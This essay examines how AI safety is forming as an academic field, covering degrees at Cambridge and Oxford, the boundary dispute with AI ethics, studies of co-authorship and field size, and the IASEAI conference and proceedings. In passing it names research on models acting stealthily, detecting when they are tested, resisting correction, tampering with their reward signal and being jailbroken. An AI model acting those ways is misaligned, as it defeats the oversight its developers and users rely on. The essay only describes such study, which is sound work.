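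People can do both a fellowship and a PhD. Mason-Williams was already a doctoral student when the Valencia course began, and its organisers aimed it partly at graduate students. Also, 600 applications for a free course do not prove that as many people would have paid for a master's degree. So it would be premature to say that fellowships have replaced the PhD, even if they have made it less necessary for many jobs.

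Programmes such as MATS have not replaced the doctorate for people who want to become professors. A MATS alumnus without a doctorate may be an excellent safety researcher, but will struggle to get a university post and so will not supervise doctoral students. If enough of the best people skip the doctorate, AI safety could grow quickly while universities run short of people to hire in it.

### Teaching at Cambridge and Oxford

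Cambridge's centres have used teaching to become a more permanent part of their university, although none of their degrees has "AI safety" in its title. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) began with a grant of just over $15 million, meant to last ten years (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*). Bostrom was to lead its Oxford branch and Russell its Berkeley one. At that stage, CFI was a research centre funded by temporary grants, like FHI.

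The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) took its first master's students in October 2021, for a two-year, part-time degree in AI ethics that it runs with Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, according to Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*. The course is for working professionals and covers topics such as privacy, surveillance and algorithmic bias. CFI's *Master of Studies* presents being run by a research centre rather than a department as an advantage, because the centre can bring in philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists and change the curriculum as research moves on.

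The centre then added a full-time master's, the MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms. The University of Cambridge at first listed the degree under its Faculty of Philosophy. In November 2023 the university brought CFI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, part of the School of Arts and Humanities. The university's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* mentioned plans for more master's and PhD programmes.

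Cambridge carried out those plans. The University of Cambridge's *7 course(s) offered in the Institute for Technology and Humanity* lists three PhDs and four master's degrees. CFI previously had no PhD programme, but is now accepting applications for one in AI and Society that starts in October 2027. The Institute has also recruited six faculty members to teach, including an assistant professor of trustworthy AI.

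Teaching can make a centre more stable. Students pay fees, which don't depend on a donor's current interests. The university also commits to students when it admits them. A student who starts a doctorate at Cambridge in 2027 will need a supervisor until about 2031, so the university couldn't simply let every contract lapse in 2028, as Oxford did when it closed FHI. Teaching also gives staff a reason to be there that colleagues in other subjects understand, whatever those colleagues think of the research.

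CFI's ten-year grant should have been ending around now, and the centre is recruiting students for next year, which fits this explanation. But Cambridge may have let the centres teach because it had already decided to keep them, in which case their security led to the degrees. Other donors could also have replaced the Leverhulme money. Teaching also takes time away from research.

The Cambridge institute is closer to being a department than FHI ever was or Berkeley's centre is, because it has its own assistant professors and doctoral programmes. But its subject is broader than AI safety. Its doctorate in Global Risk and Resilience, for example, covers AI, climate, biosecurity and nuclear risks, depending on which supervisors are available.

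The University of Oxford's *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026) announced a master's degree in October 2026, two and a half years after FHI closed. Two existing departments, the Faculty of Law and the Department of Politics and International Relations, will jointly teach the 12-month course, and the first students will start in the 2027–28 academic year. According to the university's *A new MSc where you can lead the governance of AI*, they will study law, politics, regulation and some practical computing, and do a group project on a real problem.

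This degree should be secure, because both departments have permanent staff and would exist without it. Its directors are a professor of comparative democratic institutions and a professor of public and criminal law, and their successors may have no interest in AI. In Abbott's terms, two old disciplines are extending their jurisdiction to a new problem and dividing it between them, much as American lawyers and accountants did with tax. Employers may be happy to hire a lawyer who has taken a one-year course instead of a researcher who specialises in AI governance.

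### What the courses have in common

Cambridge's MPhil is more flexible than Florida's planned master's or the Valencia course. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* describes one core module, a recommended technical module and at least four electives, followed by a dissertation. A student can put together a programme that is mostly about AI safety. One graduate from 2023–24 says the degree's reputation and contacts helped them get a job at the UK's AI Safety Institute.

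| Topic | Florida (planned) | Valencia | Cambridge MPhil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and social effects of AI | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Law and governance | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |
| Alignment or technical safety | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |
| Benchmarks and other tests | Not listed | Compulsory | Optional |
| How AI systems are built | Not listed | Compulsory | Recommended |
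| Interpretability | Not listed | Compulsory | Not listed |
| Moral status of AI systems | Not listed | Not listed | Optional |

Three of the seven topics appear in all three programmes, but only one, the ethics and social effects of AI, is compulsory in all of them. Cambridge's core module may well touch on governance and safety too. Still, this is an odd common core for AI safety, because people disagree about whether the field includes AI ethics.

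This result is partly due to Cambridge's MPhil, which doesn't claim to be a degree in AI safety. York's programme is a fairer comparison. Its taught courses cover the technical, legal, ethical and societal sides of safe AI, so if York replaced Cambridge in the table, the first three topics would be compulsory in all three programmes, which looks much more like a shared curriculum.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the technical courses teach different ways of deciding that a system is safe. York's students learn to build a safety case for a machine in a particular hospital or air traffic control centre. Valencia's students learn to design benchmarks, red-team models, and ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to, a question that comes from psychological testing. Florida plans to teach students to build provably safe systems. Dortmund has the same aim, as do King's and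 Imperial, which use symbolic methods. Someone trained in only one of these approaches might struggle to examine a thesis that used another.

York's introductory reading list reflects local research interests. Six of its first 12 publications have at least one author from the team that proposed SAINTS. Two would be familiar to most researchers at Russell's centre: the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, and a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine learning safety by Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others. York tells applicants that the reading is optional, and academics often assign their own work. But a student who used this list to prepare for a doctorate in safe AI would learn a good deal about safety assurance in hospitals and relatively little about how to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors.

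## The dispute with AI ethics over what the field includes

Florida's planned master's degree and the Valencia course both require students to study the ethics and social effects of AI. Many AI safety researchers would leave those topics to AI ethics. If a bank's AI system rejects black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances, people in AI ethics will ask what caused the difference and who is responsible for it. Whether that research also counts as AI safety affects, among other things, who can apply for AI safety grants.

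*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a standard complaint on each side. Critics of AI safety say that speculation about future catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Critics of AI ethics say that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to help an engineer who has to change a model. Both groups want jurisdiction over the harms of AI, or at least over the ones they think matter most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to redraw the boundary between them. This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, though they are unusually open about its purpose.

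### The Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, work on biased loan decisions, privacy or misinformation counts as AI safety just as much as work on terrorists who use AI to make weapons or on systems that escape human control.

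They expect many AI safety researchers to agree with this definition when asked, but think the field often relies on narrower ideas of what it covers. One is that AI safety is about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, first defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. The 2021 paper by Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others on York's reading list emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks", and an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describes people in AI safety as generally interested in preventing catastrophes.

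The other narrower idea is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the subject from which York's doctoral centre grew. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this must mean using the engineers' methods, such as listing the ways a system can fail and estimating how likely each one is, because sharing only their aim of preventing harm would just be the Safety Conception again. This definition would exclude philosophical arguments about whether capable systems would seek power, and also proposals to license models that need a lot of computing power to train.

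Most of this evidence consists of definitions and mission statements that Harding and Kirk-Giannini selected. It shows that prominent people and organisations hold the narrower ideas, but not how most researchers decide what to read, fund or publish.

They then say that a good definition should explain what existing AI safety research has in common, and that using it should help to reduce harm.

On the first test, they argue that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text it learned from contained both. A definition that covers the instructions but not the hate speech hides this common cause. A definition broader than the Safety Conception, however, would include projects that have nothing in common.

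For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects and experts by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering. The second and third communities will pass over some good projects for reasons unrelated to merit, so they should prevent less harm. They add that the catastrophic definition favours insiders. Two teams could run much the same experiment on a current model, but only the team that already believes in the catastrophic framing would present it as a lesson about future systems, so only that team's paper would count as AI safety.

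One worry is that a broad definition of AI safety would crowd out work on catastrophes. Supporters of the definition reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm than the alternatives, but say that if it does, a community that ranks projects on their merits will still put it first.

The first argument is fairly convincing, but the second assumes too much. The first community does best because Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it as ranking projects by the harm they prevent, but adopting a new definition wouldn't enable real funders and reviewers to do that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that research on existing systems is much easier to assess. Honest reviewers might therefore keep choosing it over research on future systems, even when the latter was more important.

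When one field leaves out a problem, another can still work on it. Cardiologists leave cancer to oncologists, and AI safety researchers can likewise leave biased loan decisions to AI ethics, provided that AI ethics has enough people and money. The argument for defining AI safety broadly enough to include such problems is stronger in politics, because a minister who convenes a panel on "AI safety" may well invite only the people who use that name for their work.

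Harding and Kirk-Giannini also deny that their definition covers everything. It leaves out research on when a government may legitimately let a machine make decisions, how rejected applicants can challenge a decision, and how AI could improve democracy, because none of these is mainly about preventing harm. AI safety would therefore include some of AI ethics but not all of it. Looking for the cause of the bias in the bank's loan system would count as AI safety, but working out how applicants could appeal probably would not. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that one project can belong to two fields, and they want AI safety funders to pay for research on social harms. AI ethics researchers would gain funding from this, but their field would have to share jurisdiction over much of its subject.

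### What safety papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also argue for a broad field, but they base their argument on a review of published papers. They searched two large academic databases for papers that combined terms such as "machine learning" with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". By 1 November 2023 they had found 2,666 papers this way, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

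Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as a blurred photograph given to an image classifier. The next largest was about the difficulty of monitoring AI systems, including interpretability. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as a system resisting correction or tampering with its own reward signal, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the work engineers have long done on aircraft and medicines. They worry that tying the field to predictions of human extinction drives away people who care about safety but doubt those predictions.

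The search terms probably explain part of this result. Engineers and statisticians call a method "robust" when it copes with noisy data, so a search for that word will find many papers about noise. The review also left out online forums and most preprints (papers posted before peer review), where much of the research on alignment appears, and it ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The review is good evidence that many people work on making AI safe without any interest in extinction, but poor evidence of how large a share of the field they are. Some of them may not regard themselves as part of the field. A field needs a community as well as papers, and someone who writes about blurred photographs may never have met an AI safety researcher.

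### The case for a narrower field

If a donor funded a professorship in AI safety, the Safety Conception would allow the university to appoint a specialist in biased lending, a privacy lawyer or an expert on noisy images. The hiring committee would have no common standard for comparing them, and would probably use the standards of whichever department housed the post. One participant in the online debate about academia's role feared that universities would relabel their professors' existing work as AI safety, and under a broad enough definition that label would often be accurate.

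The broad definition therefore makes posts and degrees in AI safety easier to create, but does less to protect any particular kind of research. An employer would also learn very little from a doctorate in AI safety that could be about lending, noisy images or power-seeking machines.

A narrow definition of AI safety also protects its research agenda. Nobody has yet suffered from the failure to supervise an AI system that knows more than its supervisors, so no victims are campaigning for work on the problem and no regulator needs an answer this year. In a small field devoted to such problems, researchers don't have to defend the subject every time they apply for money. Without that protection, AI safety could follow bioethics, where the questions narrowed to matters like consent forms, which were easier to fund.

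Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, give a further reason for caution about merging AI safety and AI ethics. A forced merger might dilute the independent lines of research that separate communities can pursue. They would like the two communities to cooperate on shared problems, but leave open whether they should merge. In passing, they describe both fields as "interdisciplinary rather than disciplines in their own right".

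Breadth alone doesn't stop a field from becoming a discipline. Computer science got its own departments while covering everything from mathematical proofs to hardware, although it also had a model curriculum and thousands of employers who wanted its graduates. Defining AI safety narrowly would create other problems. If the field included only research on future catastrophes, whether it included a method for making today's chatbots honest would depend on a forecast of how closely later systems will resemble them. A government worried about deepfakes would also consult experts outside the field, and might keep relying on them when a more serious problem arose.

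Universities could avoid some of these difficulties by using the broad definition for conferences and a narrower one for jobs. A committee appointing a professor of AI alignment or AI evaluation would know what to look for without anyone having to settle what AI safety is.

### How far apart the two groups work

Roytburg and Miller measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias", and had a language model reject papers that matched a keyword but were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Safety keywords alone matched 2,874 of the papers, ethics keywords alone matched 2,959, and 609 papers matched both.

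They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers. Then they built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. With two camps of roughly equal size, the figure would be about 50% if people chose their co-authors without regard to camp.

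The 83.1% figure needs care, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, had papers that matched both kinds of keyword and so belonged to neither camp. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. For each collaboration across the divide, that makes about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics. The share within camps is then (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1%, which doesn't include a third group. They must have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one camp, and both choices make the divide look wider. However, a single paper on jailbreaking a chatbot into producing hate speech would be enough to make an author count as mixed, since "jailbreaking" is on the safety list and "hate speech" is on the ethics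 list.

Roytburg and Miller report in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics, but their results table gives this figure for authors. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, where each person in the chain has written a paper with the next. The 5% of authors with the most connections, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of these chains, and the top 1% were on 58.0%.

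Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would largely collapse without them. But in any such network, people with many co-authors lie on most of the short chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains, compared with 88.1% under the real labels, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Nearly all of the concentration comes from how AI researchers in general collaborate, with a few very prolific people in large groups, rather than from the dispute.

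Their measurements of distance also suggest a real but modest gap. A chain of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% after shuffling the labels. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were that close, so ethics authors were on average nearer to safety authors than to one another. At seven steps, the difference between pairs within a camp and pairs between camps was no longer statistically significant.

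Co-authorship is good evidence of who works with whom. Most researchers write papers with their supervisors, students and departmental colleagues, so it also reflects which departments hired them. It can't show whether safety researchers read and use ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller also don't compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring specialties. Computer vision and translation researchers probably don't write many papers together, and that isn't considered a schism. The result also depends on how the keywords classify researchers. "AI governance" is on the ethics list, so some of the researchers who left FHI to form the Centre for the Governance of AI might count as ethicists.

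Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers to see how the two groups write about each other. A language model scored how far each paper discussed the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They checked 272 of the scores by hand, and revised some of their own judgements after reading the model's explanations. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Only 59 papers did serious work on problems that the fields share, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field.

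Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. Most of the researchers probably had no reason to bring the subject up. The topics of the exceptions are more informative. About 31% of the 59 papers on shared problems were about moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 was about defending models against attacks, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Ethicists and alignment researchers can both contribute to the question of whose values a chatbot should follow, but they have found much less to discuss with each other about the engineering.

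### Agreement about risks, disagreement about evidence

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through a conference that people from both camps attend, and asked about research with human participants, such as experiments on how chatbots affect their users. They sorted respondents by type of work instead of by camp: 32 did technical work, 26 did sociotechnical work (studying AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical theory. Of the 93, 77 said they worked in more than one area.

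Respondents rated four risks from AI, including the erosion of people's skills, biased decisions and human extinction. Different kinds of researchers largely agreed about how serious each risk was, and rated biased decisions and extinction among the more serious. This is surprising if the dispute is about whether to worry about present or future harm. But people who attend a joint conference are probably friendlier to the other side than average, so the survey may have missed those who disagree most.

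The respondents differed more about what counts as good evidence. Technical researchers saw less advantage in studies with human participants than sociotechnical researchers did, and they collaborated across fields less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher argued that careful interviews with only ten people can teach you a lot, and thought an obsession with scale made such work harder to get accepted. Cost widens the gap. One interviewee put the price of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study with human participants that would have cost $300,000.

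Differences between AI safety and AI ethics do little damage while the two groups have separate reviewers and jobs, but in a single discipline the same people would judge both kinds of work. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about a supervisor who cared only about improving benchmark scores, and about fitting sociotechnical questions into a thesis that still had to look like ordinary AI research. AI ethics researchers who joined a department of AI safety might face the same pressure. An interviewee who works on governance felt that the joint conference still leaned towards AI safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence". If the two fields merged, AI ethics researchers could end up supervised by people from outside their field.

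### How big the field is

The size of the field also depends heavily on how it is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a deliberately broad definition that includes work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which many people would call AI ethics. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers published about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, and that the yearly number more than quadrupled over that period. ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, puts the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000. AI safety made up about 2% of all AI research in both counts, because other AI research was also growing quickly.

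ETO trained a machine learning model to pick out the articles and warns that the model sometimes includes ones that don't belong. ETO also counted only articles with English titles or abstracts, so it missed work published solely in Chinese.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed organisations known for working on AI safety and used their websites to estimate how many full-time staff each had working on it. His totals were about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

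Most of ETO's articles must come from researchers at organisations that aren't on McAleese's list. Researchers published an average of 7,500 of these articles a year between 2018 and 2023, so the 400 people in his estimate for 2022 would have had to write nearly 19 each to produce them all.

McAleese doesn't give a total for universities, but his tables name each organisation, so it is possible to work one out:

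| Type of work | Full-time staff | At universities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 604 | 131 | 22% |
| Policy, advocacy and other work | 489 | 53 | 11% |
| Total | 1,093 | 184 | 17% |

The 131 technical researchers belong to 16 groups, averaging about eight people each. Most of these groups are named after a single professor, such as Steinhardt's at Berkeley. No university group in either table has more than 25 people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has 75 people across the two tables, and the company Anthropic has 40 in technical research alone.

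The individual figures are rough. A member of CHAI commented that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the table. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on risks from very advanced AI. Together, these corrections would remove about 11 people and lower the universities' total share from 17% to 16%. The CHAI member's more important objection was that McAleese counted people at organisations known for AI safety, so he missed academics who work on it full time in ordinary computer science departments. McAleese agreed that the count leaves out many contributors to the field. The 17% is therefore the universities' share of the organised AI safety community, and their share of the research itself is almost certainly larger.

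The two counts differ widely for Carnegie Mellon. ETO's update places it among the world's three biggest producers of AI safety articles, with Google and Stanford. McAleese's tables list one group there, Conitzer's, with eight people. Supporters of a department of AI safety at Carnegie Mellon could cite ETO's count to argue that the university already leads the field, and opponents could cite it to argue that the university doesn't need a department to do so.

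## Conferences, journals and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Most members of a university hiring committee can't judge an AI safety researcher's work themselves, so they look at which journals and conferences accepted it. If a field has its own journals and conferences, its members decide what counts as good work. Otherwise they have to satisfy reviewers from other fields, as FHI's researchers did when they began publishing at AI conferences.

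In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that the usual standards of AI research don't suit safety research. Suppose a new method gets a chatbot to refuse 99.9% of dangerous requests, when the best earlier method managed 99%. A reviewer at a machine learning conference would probably be impressed, but the chatbot would still answer 1,000 of every million such requests, and Navaie thinks those failures matter more than the score. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something well on average, whereas safety research often has to show that a system won't do something, even when a user is trying hard to make it, or when the system behaves better in tests than it will afterwards.

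This is a good reason to have reviewers who think about worst cases, but not necessarily to give them their own discipline. Cryptographers judge a cipher by the best known attack on it, and they have kept to that standard while working in departments of mathematics and computer science, though they do have their own conferences.

AI safety still had no conference of its own in 2021, years after AI ethics had one. According to Dean and colleagues, research on fairness in machine learning grew from a workshop at a major AI conference into a separate conference, established in 2017 and now called FAccT. Another ethics conference, AIES, held its eighth meeting in Madrid in October 2025 (*Proceedings of the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, 2025).

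### A society for safety and ethics

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the closest thing AI safety has to a learned society. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI, traces the association's origins to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. International cooperation on AI then stalled, and in May 2024 Stuart Russell began chairing a steering committee to set up the association. It became an incorporated nonprofit that November, with Russell as president.

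IASEAI now has more than 2,000 members, about as many as the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities had in Montgomery's count. Its Council develops policy and gives guidance on community, research, policy and education. Some Council members come from AI ethics, including Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face. Oxford closed FHI, but its Institute for Ethics in AI has become an IASEAI affiliate.

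Much of the association's money comes from the Future of Life Institute, which also gave Russell an early grant for his Berkeley centre, CHAI. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a recommended grant of $1.85 million for general support, and its July 2026 page with the same title records another $1.95 million. Older societies can usually rely on membership dues, conference fees and journal subscriptions, but IASEAI's first conference was free to attend, according to the OECD, which hosted it. Gifts make it easier for students and small charities to take part, but they leave the association dependent on funding that may not be renewed, like the research centres whose staff belong to it.

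### Research and advocacy

The first conference took place in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before an intergovernmental summit on AI. CDAC Network puts attendance in the thousands, presumably including people who watched the livestream. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes more than 40 talks on subjects from regulation to safety engineering.

One of the talks, by Evi Micha, was about training chatbots on people's preferences. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, but people disagree, so developers have to combine their choices, much as an election combines votes. Micha showed that a standard statistical model for doing this violates basic principles of voting theory, and proposed other rules. The result matters to alignment researchers because the rule affects what the model learns to do, and to ethicists because it also affects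 whose preferences count.

The association ended the conference with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public, which included more public funding of research and measures to prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society. Russell urged the world to act decisively so that the development of highly capable AI would not be the last event in human history.

Learned societies often lobby governments, and medical associations can campaign against smoking without harming their reputations. Lobbying is harder for IASEAI because researchers who agree on how to test a model may disagree about whether governments should regulate it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that itself favours regulation, reported in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the conference had mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety, and thought the debate also needed sceptics.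 A sceptic may be reluctant to join a society with a political programme, or to trust its reviewers, even if they read the papers carefully.

In 2025 IASEAI was therefore mostly an advocacy body that held a research conference. In Abbott's terms, it was pressing the field's claim in public opinion and in law. Certifying research would help its members in the academic workplace, but IASEAI did not yet do this.

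### The 2026 proceedings

That changed with the second conference, at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) put attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. In July the association published its first peer-reviewed proceedings. According to IASEAI (2026), authors submitted 300 papers. Reviewers judged them without knowing who had written them, and authors could reply before the final decision. The conference accepted 92 (31%), roughly the rate at the big machine learning conferences.

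Only 57 of the 92 accepted papers appear in the volume in full. The other 35 (38%) were presented as "non-archival" papers, for which IASEAI provides just a title and an abstract. Conferences usually offer this option so that researchers can still publish the full paper elsewhere. Those who chose it seem to have wanted to present their work in Paris but not publish it in the volume. Some were probably lawyers or philosophers who need journal articles, and others may have hoped for a more famous conference. This isn't a bad result for a new venue, but it suggests that many researchers don't yet regard IASEAI as the best place for their work.

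The published papers cover a wide range of topics. In one, a team from Google DeepMind tests whether frontier models can act stealthily and tell when they are being tested. In another, researchers propose an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. IASEAI also lists papers on AI companies' environmental policies, legal protection under the European Union's AI Act, and a model for predicting foot complications in diabetic patients in Ontario. Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception might not cover the diabetes paper, since the harm it addresses comes from the disease. The paper is presumably relevant to AI safety because doctors can interpret the model's predictions.

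The editors intended this breadth. In their foreword, they argue that the most important questions about AI don't fit within any one discipline. They organised the sessions around questions such as what role AI should play in war, instead of giving alignment, fairness and policy a session each. Roytburg and Miller, who measure the divide between safety and ethics in the same volume, hope that combining the two will produce "a coherent discipline". The editors want only for separate communities to develop a shared vocabulary and test one another's assumptions, which people can do while keeping their posts in computer science or law.

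A professional society can help create a discipline without meaning to, because it gives scattered researchers a reason to meet and to read the same papers. The ACM did this for computing, and later recommended a model degree. IASEAI's education programme could attempt something similar, but its members would first have to agree on what every student should learn.

### Publishing inside other fields

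Most safety research still appears at conferences devoted to other specialties. Of the 12 conferences in Roytburg and Miller's data, four cover AI or machine learning in general and five cover language technology. The other three specialise in ethics or safety. They are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. Between 2020 and 2025 the 12 conferences published more than 1,000 papers a year on safety or ethics, so IASEAI's 57 papers are a small addition.

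General AI conferences are also starting to include safety research. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main societies for AI researchers, gave alignment a special track at its 2025 conference and published the papers as a separate issue of its proceedings (AAAI, 2025). *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), the contents list in the computer science bibliography dblp, includes the track again. This is consistent with Russell's argument that safety should be part of AI. It also lets doctoral students publish alignment research at a conference that computer science departments know.

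AAAI also publishes the proceedings of IASEAI and AIES. AAAI Press gives each IASEAI paper a permanent identifier so that search engines and libraries can find it. It allows ten pages plus references and doesn't publish supplementary material. Authors who need more space for technical details can post a longer version in a public repository such as arXiv, which doesn't require peer review. If a paper has many experiments, readers who want to repeat them may have to rely on this longer version, which the reviewers didn't approve.

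IASEAI invites many disciplines to its conference, but so far the publication it offers is most useful to computer scientists. In computer science, a paper at a major conference can count for at least as much as a journal article, and a tenure committee already has an opinion of AAAI and can ask colleagues about IASEAI. Philosophers and legal scholars are mostly expected to publish journal articles or books, so a ten-page paper in the proceedings of a new conference will help their careers much less. An assistant professor of law who wants tenure will probably still send their best article to a law journal.

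AI companies publish safety research on their own websites, often when they release a model. Their researchers can study systems that academics can't access, and a report can influence the field within days. But the company decides what to disclose, and outsiders often can't repeat the experiments. A committee can ask experts to assess such a report, but it can't treat the company's decision to publish as an independent judgement.

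### The Alignment Forum

AI safety researchers also publish a great deal on web forums, especially the Alignment Forum. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly. Readers comment and vote on posts, and may finish discussing one in less time than a conference takes to assign reviewers.

The first argument for publishing on forums is speed. IASEAI's proceedings came out nearly five months after the conference, and authors had submitted their papers well before it. By the time a paper appears, developers may have replaced the model it is about. Forums also let people publish work that is awkward to submit to a journal, such as a half-finished argument, a failed experiment or a two-page objection to somebody else's theory. A young researcher can dispute a famous one in public and get an answer the same day, whereas a referee's objections usually go unpublished.

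In comments, members of two university centres corrected McAleese's figures for their own staff, which an anonymous referee might not have been able to do.

Those corrections depended on the right people happening to read the post. Nobody has to check the code behind a forum post or read the literature that its author ignored, and the many comments on a popular post may discuss its style without addressing its statistics. Votes are a poor substitute for review because readers may vote for a post they find clear, amusing or agreeable without testing its claims. Peer reviewers also miss mistakes, but an editor has at least asked them to check the work.

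Tenure committees can make very little use of forum votes from people they don't know. The standard solution is to post an idea on the forum and later turn it into a conference paper. That takes time, and it favours ideas that computer scientists already know how to review. Researchers outside universities have less reason to do this, so some of the field's arguments stay on the forum, where academics in other subjects rarely look.

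### A close-knit community

In their 2024 ethnography, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues criticised more broadly how the field produces knowledge. They examined four of its activities: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, doing safety research, and running prize competitions. They traced the community's ideas to effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they can spread the community's ideas.

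A student might read about catastrophic risk on a forum, ask a careers adviser from the same movement what to do about it, and enter an essay competition judged by prominent forum members. If the essay does well, a donor who knows the judges may fund a research project. Even if everyone involved is honest, they may give the student little reason to question the assumptions they all share. People who reject those assumptions will probably drop out early, leaving researchers who agree with one another more than the evidence justifies.

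People in the field can answer that every new specialty looks like this at first. Frickel and Gross would expect this of any successful movement, and few established disciplines wanted to fund research on superintelligence in 2005. Beliefs aren't false just because a group shares them. The forums are also full of disagreement, and outsiders can read all of it, unlike the discussion in most departments' seminars.

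These answers are reasonable, but they don't address the problem of who checks the work. People who disagree on a forum have often already accepted that the subject matters and that certain methods are sensible. Someone from another tradition might object to the question itself. The dispute with AI ethics has produced many such objections, though they weren't always put in a way that made people want to listen.

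IASEAI might help here, since it puts safety and ethics researchers on the same programme and its reviewers don't see authors' names. Yet its leadership shows how small the organised field still is. Of the three editors of the 2026 proceedings, Mark Nitzberg has long been CHAI's executive director and has also served as IASEAI's interim executive director. Jaime Fernández Fisac is the CHAI alumnus who became a professor at Princeton, and he co-wrote at least two papers in the volume. Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote, with Gyevnár, the two studies on how AI safety relates to other research. None of this is improper, since editors of a new conference are usually active researchers who know its founders, and anonymous review exists partly to deal with papers by insiders. But the association will be a more convincing check on the AI safety community when more of its editors come from outside that community.

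### A code for safety research

In July 2026, Navaie proposed a written code of standards for the field. It has eight principles, including independent verification and careful reporting of uncertainty, and a three-level scale that conferences, funders and companies could use to score research. The code also sets four levels of disclosure, because complete openness could give attackers working instructions or reveal commercial secrets. A high score would mean that outsiders could inspect the evidence for a safety claim and challenge it, but it would not certify that an AI system is safe.

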